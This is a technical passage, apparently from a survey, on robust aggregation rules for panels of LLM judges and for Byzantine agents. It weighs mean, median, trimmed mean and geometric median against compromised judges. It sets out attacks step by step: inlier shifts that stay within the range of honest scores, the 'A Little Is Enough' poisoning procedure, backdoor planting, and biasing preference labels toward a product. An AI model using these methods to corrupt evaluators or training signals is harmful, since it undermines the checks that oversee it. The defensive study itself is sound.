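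The habits of assuming the worst about faulty members and stating $f$ openly do carry over to panels of AI judges. Schneider prefers the claim that a system tolerates a given number of faults to a statistic such as the mean time between failures, because the claim makes the assumptions explicit. A developer might claim that a panel of seven judges has at least a 73.7% chance of labeling any item correctly, provided that no more than two judges are compromised on that item and that the honest ones are 80% accurate with independent errors. A critic can challenge each part of that claim, but has much less to challenge in a benchmark score of 97%, which leaves out what happens under attack. The counting bound holds even if the compromised judges collude, but choosing a realistic $f$ requires a rough estimate of how likely one attack is to compromise several judges.

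### An experiment with up to seven attackers

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) added attackers to a panel one at a time. In their system, DecentLLMs, several worker models answer a question, and evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system combines the scores with the geometric median, which extends the median to several scores at once, and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

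The test used one question from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Ten workers answered, one of them compromised. The eight honest evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The number of Byzantine evaluators varied from one to seven, and each gave the compromised worker's answer 100 points and every other answer 0. The system picked a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but picked the compromised worker's answer with seven.

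Seven attackers among 15 evaluators are a minority, so by simple counting the method should tolerate them. Jo and Park treat seven as beyond the method's theoretical limit, but they state that limit in two different ways. Their formula for the geometric median, $f \le \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, allows seven attackers among 15 evaluators, while the strict inequality they use to explain the failure allows only six.

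Disagreement among the honest evaluators seems a better explanation than the exact limit. The theoretical guarantee limits how far attackers can move a combined score, but selecting the right answer also requires a correct answer's score to stay above the attacker's. The honest evaluators' scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100 points. With three or more Byzantine evaluators, some of the honest workers' answers already ranked below the attacker's.

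The published scores suggest that a different rule, taking the ordinary median of each answer's total points, would have withstood the attack. With seven attackers among 15 evaluators, the median for an honest worker's answer falls to the lowest score any honest evaluator gave it, and the median for the attacker's answer rises to the highest. The two best honest answers, both correct, would have scored 66 and the attacker's answer 39.

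The result comes from one question and one crude attack, so it doesn't establish a general threshold of six. The compromised workers inserted advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could easily mark their answers down. Jo and Park acknowledge that the system would be more vulnerable if the attacker's answer could earn high scores on its merits.

### Other Byzantine-style designs for language models

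*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that its design tolerates six Byzantine agents out of seven. If this were true of real attackers, it would contradict the counting bound. However, the Byzantine agents in the experiment were only weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. Each task had ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong.

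The design selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence, and when all of them could communicate, the group got 90% of the math questions right but only 30% of the safety questions. The other version estimates confidence from a model's internal activations and was right every time. The experiment shows that confidence can help pick out the better model when no agent is cheating. But a compromised agent could state a confidence of 100%, and an attacker who controls a model's weights might be able to shape its activations as well.

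*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of Qwen3 models could settle on one of the numbers their members had initially proposed, where no number was better than any other. With no attacker present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. For the larger of the two models tested, mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Groups that included real attackers mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

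In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, based on a small Llama model, and a growing number of attackers. The groups often failed to agree even when $n \ge 3f+1$. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that some suitable procedure exists, because prompting models to converge is not such a procedure. When each agent discarded the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest proposals before responding, the groups agreed nearly every time.

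The filter kept working with more attackers than the $3f+1$ limit allows, because the attackers pushed toward the ends of the scale, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas warn that attackers who stay within the range of honest proposals could evade it. They also tried a filter set for six attackers when there were none, two or four, and the groups agreed in all ten trials of each setup. Overestimating $f$ did no harm in this game, but the only goal was agreement and there was no correct number.

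*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this kind of filtering to ordinary language by having each agent assess how much to trust the messages it receives. Such designs make sense for agents with no common operator. A developer with a trusted aggregator can avoid the problem, since counting seven votes always produces a result and the judges don't have to persuade each other.

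He and Yu's system is closer to a panel of judges, because it has a trusted component that acts on the reviewers' signed votes. It draws reviewers from different model families and requires stronger approval for riskier changes. In a test on 500 scenarios, it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer. These safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, and they don't guarantee that the system can withstand a specific number of compromised reviewers.

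Requiring more than a simple majority is useful for labels too, if one kind of error is much worse than the other. If two judges on the seven-judge panel are compromised and the panel accepts an answer only when at least five judges approve, it accepts 5.8% of bad answers, down from 26.3% under a simple majority. But the two compromised judges can now block good answers much more easily. If they vote against good answers, all five honest judges have to approve, and the panel rejects 67.2% of good answers. Even with no attacker, it rejects 14.8% of them, compared with 3.3% under a simple majority.

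## Choosing a rule for numerical scores

An attacker who compromises a judge has more options if the judge reports a score than if it votes, because a score can be wrong by a little or a lot. This makes no difference if the developer takes the median score from an odd number of judges and only checks whether it reaches a fixed threshold. The median reaches the threshold exactly when most of the scores do, so the result is the same as under a majority vote, and the earlier figures for compromised judges still apply. The choice of rule matters when the developer uses the number itself, for instance as a reward in training, or averages the scores before comparing them with the threshold.

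### Four rules and their breakdown points

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the judges' scores for one answer, and $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ the same scores in order. The mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The trimmed mean, with $t$ scores dropped at each end, is

$$\frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n-t} x_{(i)}$$

The median of an odd panel is $x_{((n+1)/2)}$.

Many rubrics ask for several scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Each judge $i$ then reports a list of $d$ numbers, $\mathbf{y}_i$. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately. The geometric median treats each list as a point in $d$-dimensional space and picks the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points:

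$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert$$

For a single attribute and an odd panel, this is the ordinary median.

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push its result arbitrarily far. The table lists breakdown points for unbounded scores and an odd number of judges.

| Rule | Breakdown point | With seven judges | What the developer must know | Cost when nobody is compromised |
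|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | 1 of 7 | nothing | none, if errors are random and well-behaved |
| Trimmed mean | $(t+1)/n$ | 2 of 7 for $t=1$ | how many judges may be compromised | between the mean and the median |
| Coordinate-wise median | $(n+1)/2n$ | 4 of 7 | nothing | up to about 25% more error |
| Geometric median | $(n+1)/2n$ | 4 of 7 | a common scale for all attributes | same as the median for one attribute, less for several |

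The trimmed mean is only a separate option on larger panels. With three judges, dropping one score at each end leaves the middle score, which is the median. With five judges the developer can drop one at each end, but dropping two gives the median again. A $t$ that is too small lets bad scores through, and one that is too large throws away good ones. (Acharya and colleagues define trimming differently, as dropping the reports farthest from the mean. From scores of 8, 6 and 0 their version drops the 0 and returns 7, where the median is 6.)

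Three-judge panels are common, and the choice between mean and median changes their scores even without an attacker. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges, or the mean of two when one is excluded for coming from the same company as the model under test. A comparison of the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores found that, for the two attributes that needed the most professional judgment, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

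The median loses some accuracy because it takes the middle score and uses only the order of the others. For normally distributed errors and a large panel, *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives its efficiency as $2/\pi$, or 63.7%, of the mean's. A median of 100 independent judges is thus about as accurate as a mean of 64, and its typical error is 25% larger than the mean's would be with the same 100 judges. The increase in error is smaller on small panels, about 16% for three judges and 21% for seven.

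The geometric median loses less accuracy relative to the mean when there are several attributes. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) cites a result by Brown that its efficiency approaches the mean's as the number of attributes grows, provided the errors are normal and equally large in every direction. With five attributes and a large panel, its efficiency is about 91%, which means roughly 5% more error than the mean.

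### Computing the geometric median

No formula gives the geometric median for two or more attributes, so a program has to approach it step by step. The standard method is the Weiszfeld iteration, which Acharya and colleagues use in this form:

1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current estimate to each judge's point.
3. Give each judge a weight of one divided by that distance. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.)
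4. Take the weighted average of the judges' points as the new estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimate barely moves.

The procedure stops where the judges' pulls on the estimate cancel out. Each judge pulls toward its own point with the same strength, however far away that point is, whereas under the mean the pull grows with distance. A compromised judge therefore gains nothing by moving its report farther out in the same direction.

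Acharya and colleagues illustrate the rule with two attributes scored from 0 to 5. The correct scores are (2.5, 2.5), three honest judges report scores near them, and a fourth judge reports (0, 5). If the honest judges all report exactly (2.5, 2.5), the iteration runs as follows:

| Step | Estimate | Fourth judge's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start (mean) | (1.875, 3.125) | 25% |
| 1 | (2.250, 2.750) | 10% |
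| 2 | (2.411, 2.589) | 3.6% |
| 3 | (2.470, 2.530) | 1.2% |
| 4 | (2.490, 2.510) | 0.4% |

The remaining error shrinks to about a third at each step. For a typical panel the whole calculation takes microseconds.

The example is meant to show why the geometric median is better than the coordinate-wise median. Acharya and colleagues argue that each of the fourth judge's scores looks plausible by itself, since 0 and 5 are both on the scale, and that only the distance between whole reports reveals the problem. But the coordinate-wise median returns (2.5, 2.5) without the bad report having to be identified. The scores for the first attribute are 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and those for the second are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, so both medians are 2.5.

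The two rules can give different results when honest judges disagree. Suppose two honest judges report (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the compromised judge again reports (0, 5). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which is 0.71 from the correct point. The geometric median is about (2.21, 2.79), which is only 0.41 away because it partly averages the two honest reports. If the honest judges instead report (2, 3) and (3, 2), both rules return (2, 3). The practical advantage of the geometric median therefore depends on how real judges disagree, and has to be measured in experiments.

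### Why the mean fails, and what a range check changes

Acharya and colleagues model a bad judge with Huber contamination, a standard model in robust statistics. For each item, judge $i$'s report comes from one of two distributions:

$$\mathbf{y}_i \sim (1-\alpha_i)P_i + \alpha_i Q_i$$

With probability $1-\alpha_i$, judge $i$'s report comes from a distribution $P_i$ whose mean is the correct score. With probability $\alpha_i$, it comes from $Q_i$, which can be any distribution. The average $\alpha$ over the panel must be below one half. Under the model, judges also err independently, and honest reports rarely fall far from the correct score.

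In this model, the average error of the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(\mu_i - \mathbf{y}^\star)$$

where $\mathbf{y}^\star$ is the correct score and $\mu_i$ is the average of $Q_i$. Nothing limits $\mu_i$, so nothing limits the error, even if only one judge is ever corrupted. Adding judges doesn't help either, since the attacker can make the bad reports more extreme in proportion. This is the result behind the claim that the mean has "unbounded bias" under any contamination.

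This attack's weakness is that it requires extreme scores. Suppose that one of seven judges gives a corrupted score on 10% of items. To shift the panel's mean by one point on average, those scores have to miss the correct score by 70 points. No valid score on a scale from 0 to 10 can do that, so a program that discards out-of-range numbers would block the attack.

With such a check and a scale from 0 to $K$, a compromised judge can change its own score by at most $K$, so $f$ of them can move the mean by at most

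$$\frac{fK}{n}$$

On a ten-point scale, one compromised judge in seven can shift the mean by at most 1.43 points. The judge can shift it without limit only by giving scores outside the scale. Out-of-range scores also occur without an attacker. The lowest score in Acharya and colleagues' data for one benchmark was −1, on a scale that starts at 0.

A shift of 1.43 points can still reverse a label. Take seven honest scores of 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5, and let an attacker take over the judges with the highest scores and report 0 for each:

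| Compromised judges | Mean | Trimmed mean (one at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.43 | 6.40 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.29 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 4.60 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 3.40 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 0 |

One compromised judge pulls the mean below an acceptance line of 6, while the median stays above the line with two. The trimmed mean, set to tolerate one compromised judge, stays above the line with one but is only slightly better than the mean beyond that. With four compromised judges, the median falls to 0 and is the furthest of the three from the honest result, while the mean is the closest, although still badly wrong.

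The breakdown point is a poor guide on a bounded scale. An attacker can force the mean to the end of the scale only by controlling every judge, so the mean would have a breakdown point of 7 in 7 and look like the safest rule. A more useful measure for the developer is how far a given number of compromised judges can move the result. For the median, this depends on how much the honest judges disagree. If six honest judges report 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9, a single compromised judge can place the median anywhere from 1 to 9 but can move the mean by at most 1.43.

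### What the error bound guarantees

The theoretical case for the geometric median rests on a geometric fact that Acharya and colleagues take from earlier work by Minsker. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the reports, less than half, can be anything at all, and that all the others lie within a distance $r$ of the correct point. The geometric median is then within $C_\alpha r$ of it, where

$$C_\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}$$

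On a panel of seven, $C_\alpha$ is 1.01 with one compromised judge, 1.09 with two and 1.51 with three. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half. This guarantee is deterministic and doesn't assume that the judges are independent, but it weakens as $r$, the error of the worst honest judge, grows.

It also gives a better argument for the geometric median than the two-attribute example. Suppose that four honest judges score four attributes, and each overrates a different attribute by one point. Three compromised judges report the maximum for everything. Each attribute then has three correct scores, one that is a point too high, and three maximum scores. The coordinate-wise median is therefore a point too high on all four attributes, which is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the correct scores. The geometric median can't be more than 1.51 away. This arrangement is contrived, and on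 a single attribute the ordinary median does better than either figure, because it stays within the range of the honest scores as long as they are the majority.

The main theorem adds a probabilistic estimate of $r$. For honest errors of typical size $\sigma$ and a slack $\beta$ that the developer is free to choose, the error of the geometric median is at most

$$C_{\alpha+\beta}\;\sigma\left(C_1\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{8\ln\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\beta}}\right), \qquad C_1 = 2\sqrt{2\ln 5} \approx 3.59$$

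with probability at least $1-e^{-n\beta^2/2}$.

The bound is almost uninformative for the panels in the experiments. With three judges, five attributes, 30% corruption and the recommended slack of 0.1, it is about $17\sigma$ and holds with a probability of at least 1.5%. Raising that probability to 95% with the same slack would take about 600 judges. Two reports on five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, can be at most 8.9 apart, so the bound would be informative only for $\sigma$ below about 0.53.

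The bound also doesn't shrink as the panel grows. An earlier version of the theorem had the error falling with $\sqrt{n}$, and the abstract that Acharya and colleagues submitted to the ICML conference still gives that rate, but the full paper withdraws it as incorrect. A separate result shows that every rule has some error that adding judges can't remove. If honest errors are normal and 30% of reports are corrupted, the attacker can make two possible correct scores $1.13\sigma$ apart produce identical patterns of reports, so a developer couldn't tell them apart with any number of judges.

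### The RoPoLL experiments

RoPoLL is Acharya and colleagues' name for a panel that uses the geometric median in place of the mean. They tested it with 13 open-weight judges, from Gemma at 4 billion parameters to Mistral Large 3 at 675 billion, on three benchmarks:

- **HelpSteer 2:** 1,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- **UltraFeedback:** 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
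- **HelpSteer 3:** 100 pairs of answers in several languages, with a single preference score from −4 to 4. Because there is only one attribute, the geometric median is here just the ordinary median.

They formed four panels of three judges each from the pool. They then randomly replaced individual reports with four kinds of bad report, at rates from 10% to 50%. The measure is root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference scores, and it gives large errors extra weight.

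| Corruption | What the bad report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy-far | the correct score plus 10 plus wild random noise, mostly out of range | mean worse by one to three orders of magnitude |
| Bimodal-random | the lowest or highest score for each attribute, by coin flip | geometric median about 19% better (1.18 against 1.45) at a 30% rate |
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute | the two rules within 0.3 |
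| Inverted | the correct score mirrored across the scale | the two rules within 0.3 |
| None | no bad reports | geometric median worse by at most 6.4%, typically 0.9% |

The largest gap is on HelpSteer 2 at a 40% rate, where the mean's error is 4,951 and the geometric median's is 9.2. Scores run from 0 to 4, and even an error of 9.2 is larger than any in-range answer could produce, so a developer who ignored the judges and always recorded a 2 would have done better. The geometric median fails here because two or more of the three reports are bad on 35% of items. A range check would have removed nearly all of the bad reports before either rule was applied. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median on this test.

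The 19% improvement is the more useful result, because every bad report was on the scale and both rules used the same three judges and the same amount of computing. This was also the only test in which the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median. With the geometric median, the panel had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for Mistral Large 3, which has 18 times as many parameters and was tested under the same corruption. That comparison favors any panel, because a single judge has no other reports to offset one that is replaced. Still, most of the gain seems to come from the rule, since averaging the three small judges' scores lowered the error only to 1.45.

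The 0.3 described as a "little difference" on zeros and inverted scores is as large as the gap of 0.27 behind the 19%. Acharya and colleagues explain the similarity by saying that such corruption leaves the mean unchanged when the bad score is at the middle of the scale. This explanation fits HelpSteer 3, where 0 means no preference, but not HelpSteer 2, where 0 is the lowest score, or UltraFeedback, where 0 isn't on the scale.

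A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose that honest judges are always right and that each of three judges has a probability $r$ of giving the same wrong score. If one does, the median is exact and the mean is off by a third of the gap. If two do, the median is off by the whole gap and the mean by two thirds. Working through the probabilities, the median has the lower RMSE only if

$$r < \frac{1}{6}$$

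At a corruption rate of 30%, two or more of the three reports are bad on 22% of items, and these failures would outweigh the median's advantage on the rest. With a larger panel, the median would keep its advantage up to a higher corruption rate. The calculation leaves out honest errors, so it can't predict the experimental figures, but it shows that a robust rule on three judges relies on corruption being rare.

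Acharya and colleagues also ran a control in which the replacement reports were the correct scores plus moderate random noise. All the rules improved as the replacement rate rose, because the replacements were more accurate than the real judges' reports. The mean did slightly better than the other rules. This supports their view that a robust rule helps when reports are wrong in a consistent direction, but not when they are merely imprecise.

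None of these tests involved an attacker who responded to the rule. They corrupted judges independently and at random, whereas an attacker would control the same judges throughout and could choose which items to target. The inverted reports were based on the correct score, but simply reversed it. An attacker who kept reports just inside the range of honest disagreement might do more damage to a median than any of the four types. Acharya and colleagues also tried the trimmed mean only in simulations, not on the three benchmarks, so the experiments don't show whether it would have done as well there.

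### Unreadable replies

The "zeros" test imitates the false zeros that some programs record for unreadable replies. The natural rate of such replies averaged 0.6% across the 13 judges on HelpSteer 2, with a maximum of 2.4%. The average was 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, and UltraFeedback had no unreadable replies.

The maximum of 33% for the smallest judge is hard to reconcile with the chart in the workshop version of Acharya and colleagues' paper, where none of the 13 open-weight judges fails on more than 16% of HelpSteer 3 items. The 33% probably comes from one of three Claude models that they ran only on that benchmark and left out of the chart. If so, the fault isn't confined to small judges.

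A median can tolerate an occasional false zero, but each one reduces the number of other bad scores it can tolerate. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) describes a panel of five judges that takes the median on each dimension of harm. Its evaluation script would have counted an unreadable reply as 0.0 on every dimension, although the reported runs had no unreadable replies. The project's code also contains a version that leaves such replies out, which is the better choice.

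The same paper overstates what the median guarantees. It claims that if two of the five judges are adversarial, the result equals the median of the three reliable ones. Suppose the reliable judges report 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the adversarial judges both report 1. The median of all five is 0.5, while the median of the reliable three is 0.2. Two adversarial judges can move the result as far as the highest or lowest reliable score, but no further.

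### Which rule to use

Discarding unreadable and out-of-range reports has no downside and should come before any of the rules. If the developer needs only a total score, it's simpler to add up each judge's attribute scores and take the median of the totals. That rule would also have withstood the attack in Jo and Park's experiment. If the developer needs the whole set of attribute scores, the geometric median makes sense, but the attributes must share a scale. Otherwise, an attribute scored from 0 to 100 would outweigh one scored from 0 to 5.

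| Type of score | Panel size | Feared failure | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | any | independent random errors only | mean |
| One score, or a total of several | 3 | one bad report, on a small share of items | median |
| One score, or a total of several | 5 or more | at most $t$ compromised judges, with $t$ known | trimmed mean that drops $t$ at each end |
| One score, or a total of several | 5 or more | an unknown minority of compromised judges | median |
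| Several attributes, each used separately | 3 or more | bad scores on some attributes | coordinate-wise median |
| Several attributes, used together | 3 or more | reports that are extreme on many attributes at once | geometric median |
| Any | 2 | one compromised judge | none of these rules; the mean limits the shift to $K/2$ |
| Any | any | half or more of the judges compromised | none of these rules |

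## How a compromised judge shifts a median while looking ordinary

Two compromised judges on a panel of seven can move the median within the range of the honest scores, though not outside it, by giving scores that an honest judge might well have given. This is known as an inlier attack, and the median's high breakdown point, four judges in seven, doesn't protect against it. The damage depends mostly on how much the honest judges disagree.

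### Half a rank per compromised judge

Suppose that $n$ is odd and $f$ judges, a minority, are compromised. Sort the $h = n - f$ honest scores from lowest to highest. Their median has rank $(h+1)/2$. If the compromised judges all report at or above the highest honest score, the honest scores keep their ranks and the panel's median becomes the honest score with rank

$$\frac{n+1}{2} = \frac{h+1}{2} + \frac{f}{2}$$

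Each compromised judge therefore moves the median by half a rank among the honest scores. (If $f$ is odd, the honest median lies halfway between two scores, so half a rank takes it to one of them.)

A rank can be worth several points or none. Take honest scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and let two compromised judges both report 9, or both report 0:

| Rule | Five honest scores | With two 9s added | With two 0s added |
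|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 7.57 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Median | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The 0s are obvious outliers and move the mean most. The 9s move it least, and they are not outliers, since an honest judge also gave a 9. The attackers could be even less conspicuous by reporting two 8s, which would also raise the median to 8.

Two 9s from compromised judges would have left the median at 7 if the honest scores had been 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, but would have raised it from 7 to 9 if the honest scores had been 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

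The average shift is easy to work out if honest errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The next table assumes seven judges, with each compromised judge copying the highest honest score:

| Compromised judges | Mean | Trimmed mean ($f$ dropped at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.18\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.20\sigma$ |
| 2 | $0.33\sigma$ | $0.55\sigma$ | $0.50\sigma$ |
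| 3 | $0.44\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |

The worst case is larger. *Giskard* (2026), which describes a private aggregation scheme for decentralized learning, proves that the median stays within

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f}}$$

honest standard deviations of the honest mean, apart from a small rounding term. For seven judges that is 1.41, 1.58 and 2.00 standard deviations with one, two and three compromised. To turn any of these figures into points, the developer has to measure how much honest judges disagree.

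### When the label is a comparison

A one-point shift may not matter much if the developer only wants a rough score, but it matters more when the label records which of two answers scored higher. Suppose the five honest judges give answer A the scores 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and each gives answer B one point more. The two compromised judges each give A a 9 and B a 6, and both scores are within the range of the honest judges' scores for that answer.

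| Method | A | B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the honest scores | 7 | 8 | B |
| Median of all seven | 8 | 7 | A |
| Trimmed mean of all seven | 8 | 7 | A |
| Mean of all seven | 7.57 | 7.43 | A |
| Each judge votes for the answer it scored higher | 2 votes | 5 votes | B |

Every honest judge prefers B, yet all three score rules pick A. The rules combine the scores for each answer separately, which loses track of which judge gave which score. The honest scores vary because some judges are stricter than others, but a strict judge is strict about both answers.

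The developer can avoid this by subtracting each judge's score for A from its score for B and taking the median of the differences. The honest differences are then all +1 and the compromised ones −3, so the median difference is +1 and B wins. This helps even if a judge's errors on the two answers are unrelated. In that case, with two compromised judges out of seven, the average swing is about $0.70\sigma$, compared with $0.99\sigma$ for the difference between separate medians.

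An attacker can do harm through wrong labels on close pairs by favoring whichever answer mentions a certain product. On a close pair, that mention may be the main difference for the model to learn from. Random mistakes on these pairs do little harm, because the two answers are almost equally good.

### The attack's origin in distributed learning

In distributed learning, many machines, called workers, each train a copy of a model on part of the data. A server combines their results and sends the combined model back for another round. Defenses against compromised workers used to assume that a harmful report had to be far from the others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that it doesn't. Their attack goes through these steps in each round:

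1. From the compromised workers' own honest results, estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each model parameter $j$. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's results.
2. Work out how many honest workers must lie beyond the attacker's value for that value to become the median. This number is $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1\rfloor - f$.
3. Choose $z$ as large as possible while still expecting about $s$ workers to lie more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean.
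4. Have every compromised worker report $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

With 24 compromised workers out of 50, $s$ is 2 and Baruch and colleagues get $z = 1.75$. That seems slightly too high, because their formula treats the two outliers as a fraction of all 50 workers, though both must come from the 26 honest ones. Using 26 gives about 1.43. In their experiments they used 1 or 1.5 to leave room for estimation errors.

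They tested the attack on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 20% of workers compromised and a shift of one standard deviation. The model's best accuracy without an attack was 59.6%, so the losses below must be relative.

| Rule | How it combines reports | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | mean of all reports | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | mean of the values nearest the median | 45% |
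| Bulyan | selects reports with Krum, then takes a trimmed mean | 52% |
| Krum | uses the one report closest to its nearest neighbors | 66% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift. In a similar test with 24% of workers compromised and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average moved by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum did worst because it selects the single report closest to its neighbors, and identical compromised reports form a tight cluster. Given the scores 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9, Krum compares each score with its three nearest neighbors and returns 9. This shifts the result by two points, compared with one point for the median.

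The same method can plant a backdoor. When the attackers trained the CIFAR10 model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner, they succeeded on 80.7% of such images under the trimmed mean and 95.1% under Krum, but only 7.3% under averaging.

Averaging is still unsafe. With stronger settings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time under averaging. Baruch and colleagues also note that an attacker who doesn't know how the server combines values could have one of its workers send extreme values, in case the server averages, and keep the rest within the honest range.

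### Attacks and defenses since 2019

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) attacked Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median by searching for the reports that would move the combined result furthest from its value without the attack. An attacker can tailor this search to any combining rule. A later version of the attack fixes the direction of the shift and optimizes only its size.

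Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that these attacks partly cancel themselves out. When they ran the 2019 attack against a trimmed mean, it did serious damage early in training, when only about 10% of its parameter shifts changed direction from one round to the next. Later more than 40% changed direction, so the shifts canceled and the model recovered. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps to one random direction and reduces the size of the shift whenever the defense seems to be filtering it out. It broke eight defenses and required no information about the honest workers' data or updates.

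The main defense also uses reports from earlier rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any rule that ignores who reported what in earlier rounds will, in some cases, leave an error that remains however long training runs. Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. The attacker's shifts are too small to distinguish from honest noise in any one round, but they add up over many rounds.

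Their remedy is momentum, where each worker reports a running average of its recent updates. Averaging over about ten rounds cuts the variance of honest reports to roughly a tenth but doesn't shrink a steady shift, so the shift becomes visible. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) treats this kind of noise reduction as essential. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also holds that a robust rule alone isn't enough, and says the best current guarantees come from a method that reduces noise in a related way.

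With momentum, the 2019 attack is much weaker but still has a small effect. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven rules on MNIST in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. With seven of 20 workers compromised, the attack left accuracy between 90.0% and 94.5%, depending on the rule. Their own rule, which ignores reports beyond a certain distance from the current estimate, scored 91.5% under this attack and at least 94% under each of the five other attacks they tried.

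A rule based on the Huber loss, which limits the influence of distant reports but doesn't drop them, did better against the inlier attack, at 94.3%. Under a cruder attack called bit flipping, it fell to 9.8%, about what random guessing would get. The example with the 9s and the 0s shows the same trade-off.

It is too early to call the problem solved. MNIST is an easy task, Baruch and colleagues did much more damage on CIFAR10, and Wang and colleagues didn't test PoisonedFL. The ranking of the rules also depends on the attack. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), two of four workers mounted a coordinated attack without trying to hide it, and Krum was the only one of four rules to withstand it.

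### What carries over to a panel of judges

Acharya and colleagues list three ways a panel differs from distributed learning: it has few members, a judge may be corrupted on only some items, and the judges score each item once, with no training loop. The rank shift doesn't depend on any of these differences, since it appears in a single set of seven scores.

The attacker can also easily estimate what the honest judges will report by having a compromised judge grade the answer honestly. That judge can then add a point or two to its score. On a whole-number scale, the median of an odd panel either stays the same or moves by at least one point, so some attempts will have no effect.

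The number of parameters doesn't carry over to judges. The CIFAR10 model had about a million, and small shifts in all of them together can ruin it, while a judge reports only one score or a handful.

Whether shifts accumulate depends on how the developer uses the scores. In testing, a shift on one item doesn't affect the next, but shifts in the same direction don't average out. If compromised judges raise the median by half a point on every answer from one model, that model's average score rises by half a point, however many items the test has. In training, the effects of labels biased in the same direction add up, as in Yang and colleagues' calculation for flipped preferences.

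The closest match to distributed learning is reinforcement learning in which the panel scores the model's newest answers in every round. The model moves toward whatever the panel overrates, and the panel then scores the resulting answers. The honest judges partly pull the model back, as honest workers do in distributed learning, so the drift need not continue forever.

### Reducing honest disagreement

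The amount a compromised judge can shift the median is proportional to how much the honest judges disagree, so the most direct countermeasure is a more precise rubric. Judges told to "Rate the quality from 0 to 10" may apply different standards. They have less room to do so when the rubric lists specific requirements and the points for each.

The best evidence comes from written answers rather than scores. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* describes a test in which attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. The researchers represented the meaning of each text numerically and measured its angle from the center of the honest texts. When the agents wrote in free prose, a cutoff loose enough to accept 90% of the honest texts also accepted the typical attack of every type.

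In a smaller follow-up with eight tasks, they changed only the format of the answers:

| Format | Typical honest distance | 90th percentile of honest distances | Typical attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
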